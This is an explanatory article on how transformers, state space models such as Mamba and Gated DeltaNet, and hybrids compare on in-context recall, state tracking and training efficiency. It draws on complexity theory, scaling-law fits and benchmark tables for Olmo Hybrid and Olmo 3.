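Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters, and an LSTM with 40 million, to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba, and the LSTM did not learn the task. They also trained the models on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on longer ones. The accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost immediately as the strings got longer, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually. One transformer, with a position encoding designed for the lookup method, stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 letters. It became less accurate when the strings contained repeated sequences of five or more letters, which suggests that it had learned to match about five letters at a time.

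Mamba and the LSTM did much better when the question came before the text. In one task, the models read a string, then a short sequence from it, and had to output what followed that sequence. Mamba and the LSTM did poorly on strings longer than those in training, since they had to store the whole string before they knew what to look for. When the short sequence came first, they could ignore everything that did not match, and they scored perfectly at every length tested.

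Jelassi and colleagues also compared two families of language models pretrained on the same text, Pythia (transformers) and Mamba, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Mamba predicted text slightly better at a given size, but this did not make it better at recalling information from the prompt. When the prompt contained a phone book with at least 70 entries and asked for one person's number, the smallest Pythia model beat the largest Mamba model. The pattern was similar for copying ordinary text. Shuffling the words makes text harder to compress, and the largest Mamba model could not copy any shuffled passage of 300 tokens. The 2.8-billion-parameter models answered questions about short paragraphs equally well, but Mamba got worse as the paragraphs got longer.

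### Retrieval can fail even when the state has room

The phone-book test should become much easier for a recurrent model if the prompt gives the name first, because the model then has to remember only one number. Large Mamba models still do much worse than transformers on this version. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) investigated why, using two Mamba-2 language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

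Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books, although the model could have worked out which entry was right from the name. Copying the gate values for the ten digits of the phone number from the marked version of the prompt into the unmarked one raised accuracy almost to the marked level. Copying them the other way removed the benefit. Enlarging those gates in the unmarked version made the model nearly perfect.

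The state therefore had enough room, and the model could read the number back if it had stored it properly. The problem was that the model recognised the right entry too late. Mamba computes its gates from the current token's vector, so a layer can protect a digit only if that vector already reflects that the digit belongs to the right person. Yarden and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect this from the vectors at each layer. With the extra word, the classifiers could detect it after one or two layers. Without it, their accuracy levelled off only after nearly ten, and the gates took several more layers to respond. By then, some of the layers that matter most for storing the number had already processed the text.

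Jelassi and colleagues' small models had no such trouble when the question came first, but they had trained on that exact task. General training on text may do too little to teach a model to spot relevant entries early. Yarden and colleagues suggest this as one possible cause and the design of the gates as another. A gate that also depended on the state, as in an LSTM, would have direct access to the name.

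### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning depends only partly on recall. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) studies models that receive a series of inputs x and noisy outputs $y=x\cdot\theta+\text{noise}$, and have to predict each new output without knowing θ. It measures how much their squared error, summed over the whole series, exceeds that of the best possible predictor.

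When each output arrives together with its input, the model only has to combine the evidence about θ. On long series, one layer of linear attention then makes at least $2/\sqrt3$, or about 1.15, times as much total extra error as the simplest SSM, which has one layer and fixed decay. The attention layer gives equal weight to every example in a fixed-length window. A long window gives the first few examples too little weight while they are the only evidence, and a short one discards useful evidence. The SSM's gradual decay is a better compromise. Extra layers or normalisation improve both kinds of model, but attention still tends to learn equal weighting and SSMs still tend to favour recent examples. In single-layer experiments, Mamba-2 made 1.9 times as much extra error as a LLaMA-type transformer when equal weighting was best, and the transformer made 4.3 times as much as Mamba-2 when recent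 examples deserved more weight. Training from different initial parameters largely closed both gaps.

An SSM also does well when each output arrives a fixed number of steps late. A short convolution can pair the output with its input, and the state only has to store the running estimate. In a test with a 16-step delay, the smallest transformer that scored well used 5.2 times as much memory as the smallest Mamba-2 model that did.

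Attention does better than a fixed-size memory when the model has to find a past input by its content, for instance by a label that could have appeared anywhere in the last few dozen steps. To choose among R labels, softmax attention needs a width that grows only with the logarithm of R, while the SSMs in Arda and colleagues' proof need a state that grows almost in proportion to R. When they raised the number of labels from 8 to 128, a width between 10 and 24 was still enough for the transformer, but the width Mamba-2 needed rose steeply. The softmax makes attention selective enough to pick out one item. A transformer without it did badly on this task, and Arda and colleagues proved that linear attention cannot solve the task at any fixed depth, whatever its width.

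### Following a long series of updates

Transformers have a different weakness, which is state tracking. In the shell game, for example, someone places five objects under five cups, swaps two cups at a time, and asks where an object has ended up. Code contains the same problem whenever a program changes its variables many times. State tracking is difficult because the order of the changes matters. If we start with A, B, C and swap the first two, then the last two, we get B, C, A. In the opposite order, we get C, A, B.

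We can use complexity theory to study whether a transformer can do this for any number of swaps. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates that turns input bits into an answer, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to answer. TC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially. These circuits can count using threshold gates, which check whether at least a certain number of their inputs are 1. NC1 is the class for circuits whose gates have only one or two inputs, but whose depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, and most theorists believe that NC1 is larger.

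The shell game is in NC1, because a circuit can combine the swaps in pairs, as the parallel scan does, and needs only ten rounds for 1,024 swaps. It is also one of the hardest problems in NC1. David Barrington proved in 1986 that any problem in the class can be rewritten as a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. So if TC0 circuits could solve the shell game at every length, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same.

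A transformer with a fixed number of layers is within TC0 if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length, because threshold circuits of fixed depth can then compute each layer's products, weighted sums and averages. A 32-layer transformer has the same depth whether it reads 100 swaps or 100,000. Unless TC0 equals NC1, no transformer with these limits can play the shell game at every length. But the result does not give the length at which a particular transformer fails. Since the number of rounds grows so slowly, a deep transformer might in principle handle quite long games.

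No one has proved that the classes differ. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), whether any explicit problem can be proved to lie outside TC0 remains a central open question. It still seems to be open, although AI systems have settled many other questions in complexity theory since then. None of the 40 groups of results on theoretical computer science in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) has a title that suggests a separation of the two classes. In November 2026, Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating traditional classes like these.

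### Why early state space models share the limit, and how a swap removes it

A classical RNN is well suited to the shell game because it can store the current arrangement and apply each swap as it comes. S4 and Mamba also update their state once per token, but Merrill and others proved in 2024 that they fall within TC0, just as transformers do. Mamba multiplies each entry of its state by its own decay, and the combined effect of several decays is their product, which doesn't depend on their order. A threshold circuit can compute all the products and sums at a fixed depth. A linear RNN can still solve problems as hard as any in NC1 if the matrix that multiplies its state can mix the entries and change with every token.

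Mamba-2 also cannot track parity, because its decays are positive. In *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026) proved that models with non-negative decays and a fixed number of bits per number cannot recognise whether a string of identical letters has an even length. If the same letter keeps arriving, the state eventually settles at a fixed value, but the correct answer changes at every step. Membership in TC0 does not explain this failure, because a threshold circuit can count letters.

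The delta rule can mix entries of the state, and with the doubled erasing term in Olmo Hybrid it can also reverse signs. The previous section described how this turned a state of (3, 5) into (5, 3). As matrices, with the key $k=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ and full correction strength, the ordinary and doubled rules are

$$I-kk^{\top}=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad I-2kk^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

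The ordinary rule averages the two entries, and the doubled rule swaps them. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line. Both matrices leave (1, 1) unchanged, so one eigenvalue is 1. For (1, −1), which represents the difference between the entries, the eigenvalue is 0 under the ordinary rule and −1 under the doubled rule. The doubled rule therefore allows negative eigenvalues, which reverse the sign of the difference. At other correction strengths, the ordinary rule shrinks the difference but never reverses its sign.

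For the shell game, the state can hold five numbers, one for each cup. To swap cups 1 and 3, the model uses a key with $1/\sqrt2$ in position 1, $-1/\sqrt2$ in position 3 and zeros elsewhere. One such update per swap is enough for a game of any length, as long as the state does not decay and rounding errors do not build up.

### A task that needs both abilities

Some tasks require tracking and recall together. Merrill and colleagues call one of them state-based recall and illustrate it with a program that looks up an item in a list. A small version is:

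```python
bits = [0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0]
a, b, c = 6, 1, 3
a, b = b, a
b, c = c, b
a, b = b, a
assert bits[a] == ?
```

The swaps change (a, b, c) from (6, 1, 3) to (1, 6, 3), then (1, 3, 6), then (3, 1, 6). Since a is now 3 and Python counts from zero, the answer is the fourth bit, 0. A model that ignored the swaps would look up position 6 and answer 1.

The general task has five variables, and both the list and the series of swaps can be any length. A long enough list will not fit in a recurrent model's state, and a transformer cannot track a long enough series of swaps if TC0 and NC1 differ. Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid with attention and Gated DeltaNet layers can solve the task at every length if its recurrent layers allow negative eigenvalues. The hybrid needs to switch from one type of layer to the other only once. It can track the variables first and then use attention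 to look up the bit, or it can look up the bits for all the variables, (1, 1, 0) in the example, and then apply the swaps to those bits.

They also proved a broader result about models that receive extra blank tokens after the input, which give them more room to compute. With enough blanks, transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC0, while these hybrids can solve everything in NC1, including deciding whether a long logical formula is true. Following the construction in Barrington's theorem, the attention layers rewrite the problem as a sequence of swaps, and the recurrent layers carry them out. The proofs assume an idealised form of attention that attends only to the best-matching tokens, and they show only that suitable weights exist, which training might not find.

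Merrill and colleagues tested this by training a transformer, a Gated DeltaNet model and a hybrid on short programs of this kind. They trained the Gated DeltaNet model and the hybrid both with and without negative eigenvalues. For the two tasks with swaps, the training programs included lines that revealed the variables' values along the way, to help the models learn to track them. Guessing would score about 20% on state tracking, where the answer is a number from 0 to 4, and 50% on the other tasks, where it is a bit.

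| Model | State tracking | Recall | State-based recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Falls quickly with more updates | Near-perfect | Falls as the task gets longer |
| Gated DeltaNet | Near-perfect | 67.6% with 128 bits | Falls as the task gets longer |
| Hybrid | Near-perfect | Perfect | Near-perfect |
| Gated DeltaNet, no negative eigenvalues | 22.3% with 128 updates | 67.2% with 128 bits | Weak |
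| Hybrid, no negative eigenvalues | 36.3% with 128 updates | Perfect | 57.0% with 128 swaps |

The results closely match the theory. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid still had perfect recall but lost most of its ability to track variables, and it did little better than guessing on the combined task.

### Written steps and external tools

The limit on transformers applies to a single pass through the network. A model that writes out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, makes one pass for every token it writes. In the shell game, it can write down the arrangement after each swap. To write the next arrangement, it has to find the last one and the next swap, which attention does well, and then apply that swap. A fixed number of layers can do this, so the total number of steps can grow with the length of the game.

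Very short chains are not enough. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that a model remains within TC0 if its chain grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. There are so few possible chains that a circuit can check all of them in parallel. With two symbols and 20 steps, for example, there are about a million. The argument fails for longer chains because the number of possibilities grows too fast.

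Current language models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so the theoretical limit is a poor guide to what they can do when they reason at length. The limit still adds computation, because a transformer needs thousands of extra tokens to follow a game of 1,000 swaps, while a suitable recurrent layer tracks the cups as it reads. It may also matter when a task requires a model to keep track of something but the model does not write it down.

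Writing out reasoning steps helps recurrent models less than it helps transformers. Everything a recurrent model writes passes through the same fixed-size state, so if the state has lost a phone number, further reasoning will not recover it. The model can write notes as it reads, but it has to predict which details will matter later, and the notes also take up space in the state.

Tools can help both kinds of model. If the phone book is in a file, a recurrent model can run a text search for the name and only has to remember the name and the result. Jelassi and colleagues similarly point out that people can memorise very little but can translate a whole novel if they can look back at the text. A transformer can run a program instead of tracking its variables. But tools add time, and a search is much less useful when the relevant passage uses different words or when the model does not realise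 that an earlier detail bears on the problem.

Poor recall is the harder of the two weaknesses to work around. Adding some attention layers fixes it directly, which is a strong reason to build hybrids instead of purely recurrent models.

### Kimi Delta Attention without negative eigenvalues, and with them

Merrill and colleagues note that Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5, two well-known hybrids, do not use negative eigenvalues. Their recurrent layers save memory, but the theorem on state-based recall does not apply to them, as with the hybrid in the last row of the table.

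Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Complex KDA*, examined what Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) would gain from a wider range of values. Ordinary KDA has decays between 0 and 1 and a correction strength β of at most 1. They allowed decays between −1 and 1 and let β go up to 2. Either change lets the model reflect its state, and the two together let it rotate the state as well. Take decays of −1 and 1, the key $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and β = 2:

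$$(I-2kk^{\top})\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

A quarter turn is a rotation that takes (3, 5) to (−5, 3). Gated DeltaNet cannot rotate its state in one update because it applies the same decay to every entry, so each update can make only one reflection. Mamba-3 can, but it always rotates in the same planes, so the order of its rotations makes no difference. Siems and colleagues cite a proof that one layer of this type can track only systems in which order does not matter.

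A single layer of Complex KDA can provably track any rearrangement of three or four objects, even when one token can stand for any rearrangement and not just a swap. For five objects, one layer is provably not enough under certain assumptions, but three layers are. The corresponding construction for Gated DeltaNet needs four layers.

Siems and colleagues trained single-layer models on sequences of up to 32 rearrangements and tested them on longer ones. Of the KDA variants, only the one with both changes did well with three and four objects, although its accuracy with four still declined on long sequences. With three objects, the variants with only one of the changes scored about 0.2 on a scale where guessing is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1. A model would get the same score by tracking only whether the number of swaps so far was odd or even. A harder task used half of the 120 rearrangements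 of five objects. One layer can represent the solution, but ordinary training did not find it. A smaller model did learn the task when Siems and colleagues set its initial weights close to a solution they had worked out by hand.

The benefit for language modelling was much smaller. With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training text, Complex KDA averaged 54.06% on nine standard benchmarks and KDA averaged 54.09%. In hybrids with attention in every fourth layer, Complex KDA averaged 54.37% and KDA averaged 53.92%, but the Complex KDA hybrid was worse at recall. It scored 58.9% on FDA, a test of extracting facts from documents, while the KDA hybrid scored 64.8%. Adding attention made a much larger difference on this test than the choice between the two versions of KDA, since KDA without attention layers scored only 30.4%.

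The language model did learn to use its new abilities. Negative decays appeared early in training, mostly in the first few layers, and rotations appeared mainly in the first two. Siems and colleagues do not yet know what the model uses them for. The modified layer runs at 96 to 97% of KDA's speed, but standard benchmarks contain few problems like the shell game, so they give developers little reason to adopt it.

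## How do the architectures compare when trained on the same data?

When developers train different architectures on the same text with the same recipe, the results are usually close. Small recurrent models do about as well as transformers on standard tests but much worse at extracting facts from a document. Hybrids largely avoid that weakness, and they seem to learn more from each token. One hybrid with 7 billion parameters needed 35% less text than a similar transformer to reach the same loss, and 49% less to reach the same score on a broad knowledge test. There is less evidence for larger models and for models that have gone through post-training.

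### Pure recurrent models at 1.5 billion parameters

Lahoti and colleagues trained a transformer, Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 at four sizes between 180 million and 1.5 billion parameters. They trained every model on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, in sequences of about 2,000 tokens, using the same tokenizer and training procedure. They tested the models on seven short benchmarks, which include predicting the last word of a passage and answering school science questions. They also tested the largest models on extracting facts from documents (FDA) and web pages (SWDE).

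| Model, 1.5 billion parameters | Perplexity (lower is better) | Average of seven benchmarks | SWDE | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 10.51 | 55.4% | 48.9% | 58.4% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 10.45 | 55.8% | 32.7% | 28.3% |
| Mamba-2 | 10.47 | 55.7% | 30.7% | 23.7% |
| Mamba-3 | 10.35 | 56.4% | 28.5% | 23.4% |
| Mamba-3, multi-input version | 10.24 | 57.6% | 36.3% | 29.3% |
| Hybrid with five Mamba-3 layers per attention layer | – | 56.4% | 58.5% | 65.9% |

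The first three models are too close to rank, since Lahoti and colleagues give only one result for each. Mamba-3's advantage is more likely to be real, because both versions beat the transformer at all four sizes. The advantage is small, though. Based on its perplexity, the multi-input version typically gave the correct token a probability about 2.6% higher than the transformer did. It also used more computation. Its recurrent layers take about twice as long to train as those of the ordinary version, although its feed-forward layers are slightly narrower to keep the number of parameters the same.

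On SWDE and FDA, the transformer scores much higher than every pure recurrent model. The documents in these tests are no longer than the training passages, so the recurrent models lose information even at lengths they trained on. The gap is smaller on general knowledge questions. On TriviaQA, the transformer scored 67.5% and Mamba-3 scored 64.5%.

Recurrence helped with texts longer than any in training. In one test, the model has to find a sentence hidden in unrelated text. At 2,048 tokens, the transformer always found it and Mamba-3 found it 95.4% of the time. At 4,096 tokens, the transformer never found it, while Mamba-3 still found it 50.6% of the time. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that the transformer's position encoding caused the failure. Developers normally deal with this problem by adding a training phase on long texts.

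The hybrid's average on the seven benchmarks is the same as pure Mamba-3's, but its FDA score is almost three times as high. Short benchmarks are therefore a poor test of whether a model needs attention. The hybrid's FDA score depends heavily on a minor design choice, so it doesn't show that the hybrid is better than the transformer at retrieval. Lahoti and colleagues tried five options for an extra normalisation step in the Mamba layers, and the hybrid's score ranged from 52.4% to 67.3%, compared with the transformer's 58.4%.

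Merrill and colleagues also compared pure architectures at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They used the same data, optimiser settings and evaluation throughout, and trained each model on 160 tokens per parameter. They measured bits per byte, the average number of bits a model would need to encode each byte of the correct answers to maths, coding and general questions. At the largest size, Gated DeltaNet needed 0.677 bits, the transformer 0.682 and Mamba-2 0.718. Gated DeltaNet beat the transformer at every size, but it also had more parameters. They gave the models the same number of layers and the same width, and a Gated DeltaNet layer holds more parameters than an attention layer.

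In both studies, Gated DeltaNet performs at least as well as a transformer on measures like these. Mamba-2 is marginally better than the transformer in one study and clearly worse in the other. The studies differed in their data, measures and details of the Mamba-2 models, so a small lead in one may not carry over to a different setup.

### An early comparison at 8 billion parameters

In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues trained a transformer, a pure Mamba-2 model and a hybrid of the two, each with 8 billion parameters, on 3.5 trillion tokens. The hybrid beat the transformer on all 12 standard language tasks they used. Models at this scale cost little to train compared with a commercial model, and their rankings might change with more parameters or data.

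They also tracked the models' scores during training on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The hybrid was always ahead of pure Mamba-2, but at first it was behind the transformer. It caught up after 1.5 trillion tokens and then pulled clearly ahead. If the experiment had stopped after a trillion tokens, the transformer would have looked better at MMLU. Lahoti and colleagues trained their models on 100 billion tokens, so their results may also be a poor guide to how the architectures compare on knowledge tests after a full training run.

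### Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data, code and training logs of its Olmo models, so anyone can check how similar two training runs were. To make Olmo Hybrid, Merrill and colleagues replaced three quarters of the layers in Olmo 3's design with Gated DeltaNet layers. The replaced layers used sliding-window attention, which reaches back only 4,096 tokens. In the hybrid, one full-attention layer follows every three Gated DeltaNet layers. The hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters, compared with 6.8 billion for Olmo 3. Both models were trained on between 5.5 and 6 trillion tokens, and the hybrid processed tokens slightly faster in early tests.

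Olmo Hybrid needed 35% fewer tokens than Olmo 3 to reach the same loss on web text and 49% fewer to reach the same MMLU score. On six other benchmarks, it matched Olmo 3's final performance with 19 to 58% fewer tokens. Because the two models use about the same amount of computation per token, Olmo Hybrid also reduced computation by about the same percentages.

After pretraining, both models went through mid-training (a shorter phase on more carefully selected data) and then a phase on long documents. The last four rows of the table show results on tests that the institute set aside while developing Olmo 3.

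| Test | Pretraining (Olmo 3 / Hybrid) | Mid-training (Olmo 3 / Hybrid) | Long documents (Olmo 3 / Hybrid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 23.3 / 27.0 | 59.8 / 61.2 | 54.6 / 55.1 |
| Code | 19.6 / 17.1 | 32.1 / 32.9 | 30.9 / 32.4 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 / 67.4 | 67.3 / 70.9 | 66.2 / 70.0 |
| Multiple choice, other | 71.9 / 75.5 | 78.2 / 81.3 | 78.2 / 80.4 |
| General question answering | 68.5 / 66.8 | 71.3 / 73.6 | 72.5 / 72.9 |
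| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge questions) | 31.2 / 35.7 | 36.6 / 43.1 | 37.2 / 41.7 |
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 48.6 / 52.2 | 65.9 / 68.6 | 64.0 / 65.2 |
| LBPP (programming) | 6.3 / 2.9 | 17.8 / 17.7 | 17.7 / 16.8 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 15.7 / 13.2 | 23.8 / 23.7 | 23.6 / 23.4 |

After pretraining alone, the hybrid was worse at code and general question answering. After mid-training, it led in all five main groups of benchmarks. Its lead was largest on multiple-choice questions, at 2 to 4 points in the main groups and 4.5 on MMLU-Pro. In maths and code it led by at most 1.5 points, and it was slightly behind on the two held-out tests in those subjects. The code results are some evidence against the idea that hybrids are better language models because they track state better, since that ability should clearly help with keeping track of variables.

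The hybrid's advantage is larger on long texts. RULER is a set of artificial tasks, such as finding items planted in a text, that developers can make as long as they like.

| Model and method of extending its range | 4k tokens | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, rescaled position encoding | 95.8 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, rescaled position encoding | 92.8 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
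| Olmo Hybrid, no position encoding | 92.2 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

The hybrid's headline gain over Olmo 3 at 64,000 tokens is 14.1 points, but it falls to 6.0 when both models handle position encoding the same way. The other 8.1 points come from removing the position encoding from the hybrid's attention layers. Merrill and colleagues expected this to suit a hybrid because its recurrent layers already carry information about order. The comparison doesn't include a version of Olmo 3 with the same change. At 4,000 tokens, the hybrid was about 3 points worse.

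### Was it a fair comparison?

Olmo 3 uses sliding-window attention in some of its layers, so the experiment shows that Gated DeltaNet layers are better than sliding-window layers, not that they are better than full attention. This distinction matters most for RULER. At 64,000 tokens, a sliding-window layer has direct access to only a sixteenth of the text, while a recurrent layer's state can hold traces of all of it. The distinction probably matters much less for MMLU, because most of its prompts fit within the 4,096-token window, where sliding-window attention covers the same text as full attention.

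Kimi Linear is a hybrid with three Kimi Delta Attention layers for every layer of full attention. It has 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. Moonshot trained it and a version with full attention in every layer under the same recipe, and reported that the hybrid did better. Lahoti and colleagues are more cautious, listing Kimi Linear among the large hybrids that match pure transformers while running much more efficiently. Hybrids therefore seem to do well against full attention as well as against baselines with sliding windows.

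The difference in training data is a more serious problem. Olmo Hybrid trained on an improved mix that the institute had prepared for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, while the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained on an earlier mix. Their learning rate schedules also differed, though they were close for most of the run. Merrill and colleagues saw similar trends near the start of a preliminary run on the earlier mix, which is reassuring, but the trends could have changed later in training. If the newer mix especially helped on knowledge tests, it could partly explain why the saving was larger on MMLU than on loss. Their smaller experiments avoid this problem because every architecture trained on identical data with the same settings.

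### What the scaling laws add

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its amount of training data. Merrill and colleagues used the common form

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data. A lower B means that a model needs less text to reach a given loss, while a higher β means that its loss falls faster as the text grows.

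The formula was fitted separately to transformers, pure Gated DeltaNet models and hybrids. Each fit used 35 measurements, covering seven model sizes up to 1 billion parameters, each trained on five amounts of data ranging from 10 to 160 tokens per parameter. The loss was averaged over 11 collections of text that the models had not trained on.

The exponents were almost the same. For data, β was 0.213 for the transformer (95% interval 0.15 to 0.30) and 0.219 for the hybrid (0.18 to 0.27), so there is no evidence that the hybrid improves at a faster rate. The coefficients did not differ clearly either, but when all five numbers are free to vary, a change in an exponent can offset a change in a coefficient. Merrill and colleagues therefore set both exponents to 0.22 for every architecture and refitted the other three numbers. B was then 94.9 for the transformer (88.7 to 102.0) and 83.7 for the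 hybrid (80.2 to 87.1).

That is a difference of 12%, but it has a larger effect on the number of tokens because the exponent is small. For the data terms of the two models to be equal, we need

$$\frac{94.9}{D_{\text{transformer}}^{0.22}}=\frac{83.7}{D_{\text{hybrid}}^{0.22}}$$

and therefore

$$\frac{D_{\text{transformer}}}{D_{\text{hybrid}}}=\left(\frac{94.9}{83.7}\right)^{1/0.22}\approx1.134^{4.55}\approx1.8$$

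If nothing else differed, the transformer would need about 1.8 times as much text. But E also changed in this fit, from 1.569 for the transformer to 1.597 for the hybrid, which works against the hybrid. We can see how much this matters by putting the numbers back into the formula for 7 billion parameters and 5.9 trillion tokens, with A equal to 71.8 for the transformer and 70.1 for the hybrid:

| | E | Model size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
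|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.569 | 0.490 | 0.147 | 2.206 |
| Hybrid | 1.597 | 0.478 | 0.130 | 2.205 |

At this scale, the hybrid's predicted advantage has almost vanished. The data term is so small that reducing it by 12% lowers the loss by less than 0.02, and the higher E cancels most of the gain from the other two terms. The difference in E could easily be noise, since the intervals overlap and E describes a limit far beyond any of the models in the fit. The actual 7-billion-parameter models did differ, with a loss of 2.17 for Olmo 3 and 2.14 for Olmo Hybrid. So the lower B is good evidence that hybrids learn more from limited data at small scale, but the full training runs are better evidence that the advantage lasts at larger scale.

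### How far the projections reach

Merrill and colleagues projected savings for larger models by using the fit with free exponents to calculate how many tokens each architecture would need to reach a loss of 2.474, the lowest in their small-scale experiments.

| Parameters | Tokens, transformer | Tokens, hybrid | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 776.5 billion | 587.1 billion | 1.32 | 0.67 to 4.02 |
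| 3 billion | 90.0 billion | 57.2 billion | 1.57 | 1.11 to 2.50 |
| 7 billion | 35.1 billion | 20.9 billion | 1.68 | 0.91 to 3.47 |
| 30 billion | 13.1 billion | 7.2 billion | 1.82 | 0.77 to 4.98 |
| 70 billion | 9.0 billion | 4.8 billion | 1.89 | 0.71 to 5.81 |

Only the interval for 3 billion parameters excludes a ratio below 1, which would mean that the transformer needs less text. At 70 billion, the data are compatible with the transformer needing anywhere from moderately less text to nearly six times as much.

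The choice of target is also a limitation, because a model with 70 billion parameters would pass a loss of 2.474 after 9 billion tokens, at the beginning of a normal training run. The ratio of 1.89 is therefore a projection of how quickly large models get through early training, and it need not hold for the trillions of tokens that follow. When Merrill and colleagues instead projected the best loss for a fixed amount of computation, the hybrid was clearly ahead at $10^{20}$ operations. At $10^{22}$ its projected loss was 0.042 lower, but the interval ran from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. Training Olmo Hybrid itself took about 2.6 × $10^{23}$ operations.

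The fitted laws could be checked against three finished models. The predictions for the two 7-billion-parameter models were off by 0.3%, which is impressive for laws fitted to models at most a seventh of that size. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the predicted loss was 2.05 and the actual loss was 2.02. This error is as large as the difference in loss between Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3, and there was no 32-billion-parameter hybrid to compare.

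The raw results do not show whether the benefit grows with scale. The hybrid's lead over the transformer shrank from 0.078 bits per byte at 60 million parameters to 0.013 at 1 billion. Its saving in training tokens could still be growing, because each further reduction in loss takes more text than the last. For the same reason, small errors in the measured loss cause large errors in the estimated saving.

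### Which part of the hybrid helps?

Merrill and colleagues varied the hybrid design in the same controlled setting. The proportion of attention made little difference at 1 billion parameters. Hybrids with attention in every second, fourth and eighth layer needed 0.674, 0.669 and 0.675 bits per byte, all better than the transformer's 0.682. Spreading the attention layers evenly was slightly better than putting most of them in the middle of the network. The type of recurrent layer mattered more. A hybrid with Mamba-2 layers needed 0.698 bits per byte at this size, which was worse than the transformer. This result fits poorly with the success of Waleffe and colleagues' Mamba-2 hybrid at 8 billion parameters. The length of training may explain the difference, since their hybrid also trailed the transformer on MMLU early in training.

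Merrill and colleagues argue that hybrids learn more from their data because they can express more kinds of computation. But in one of their experiments, the negative eigenvalues that let Gated DeltaNet track swaps made almost no difference to the hybrid, which needed 0.669 bits with them and 0.667 without. They acknowledge that this may conflict with their theory, although it is not known whether Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues can still perform some computations that transformers can't.

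Olmo Hybrid's advantage may also come from more stable training. Olmo 3's gradients spiked more often as training went on, while spikes in Olmo Hybrid's gradients stayed infrequent. If stability explains much of the benefit, better ways of stabilising transformers might achieve some of it without recurrence.

### The results after post-training are mixed

People use language models after post-training, so an advantage from pretraining matters less if it disappears during post-training. Merrill and colleagues applied much of Olmo 3's post-training recipe to Olmo Hybrid. They trained it first on long written-out reasoning, then on answers without such reasoning, and finally on pairs of answers to teach it to favour the better one. The table gives results after the first and last stages. Maths and code scores are much lower after the last stage because the model no longer reasons at length before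 answering.

| Test | Reasoning stage (Olmo 3 / Hybrid) | Final stage (Olmo 3 / Hybrid) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.9 / 80.5 | 69.1 / 73.6 |
| BBH | 84.1 / 84.6 | 69.3 / 57.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 94.4 / 93.8 | 79.6 / 72.9 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems) | 57.6 / 55.2 | 20.4 / 10.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 / 65.5 | 18.8 / 22.0 |
| AlpacaEval (quality of open-ended answers) | 43.9 / 49.0 | 43.3 / 56.3 |

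The hybrid kept its lead in knowledge and also did better on open-ended answers. In the reasoning stage it scored 2.4 points lower on AIME, the hardest maths test, but that is less than one of the test's 30 problems. The deficits after the final stage are harder to dismiss, because the hybrid solved half as many AIME problems as Olmo 3 and scored 12 points lower on BBH.

This might reflect the training recipe more than the architecture. The institute had developed the post-training data for Olmo 3, and Merrill and colleagues expect that adapting it to the hybrid would help. The data also differed slightly, because they added examples of tool use to the reasoning stage. The hybrid's scores also fell sharply unless they turned off two standard optimisations in the software that runs the model. They suspect that one of these introduced tiny rounding differences, which built up as the recurrent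 layers repeatedly updated their state. Storing the state with 32-bit numbers largely solved the problem.

Merrill and colleagues did not complete the reinforcement learning stage, where many current models gain much of their skill in long reasoning. For replies of 32,000 tokens, they projected that generating all the text for a full run of this stage would take 73,800 GPU-hours with Olmo 3 and 58,900 with Olmo Hybrid, even with the slower settings that kept the hybrid's output stable.

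## Which leading language models already use recurrent layers, and how good are they?

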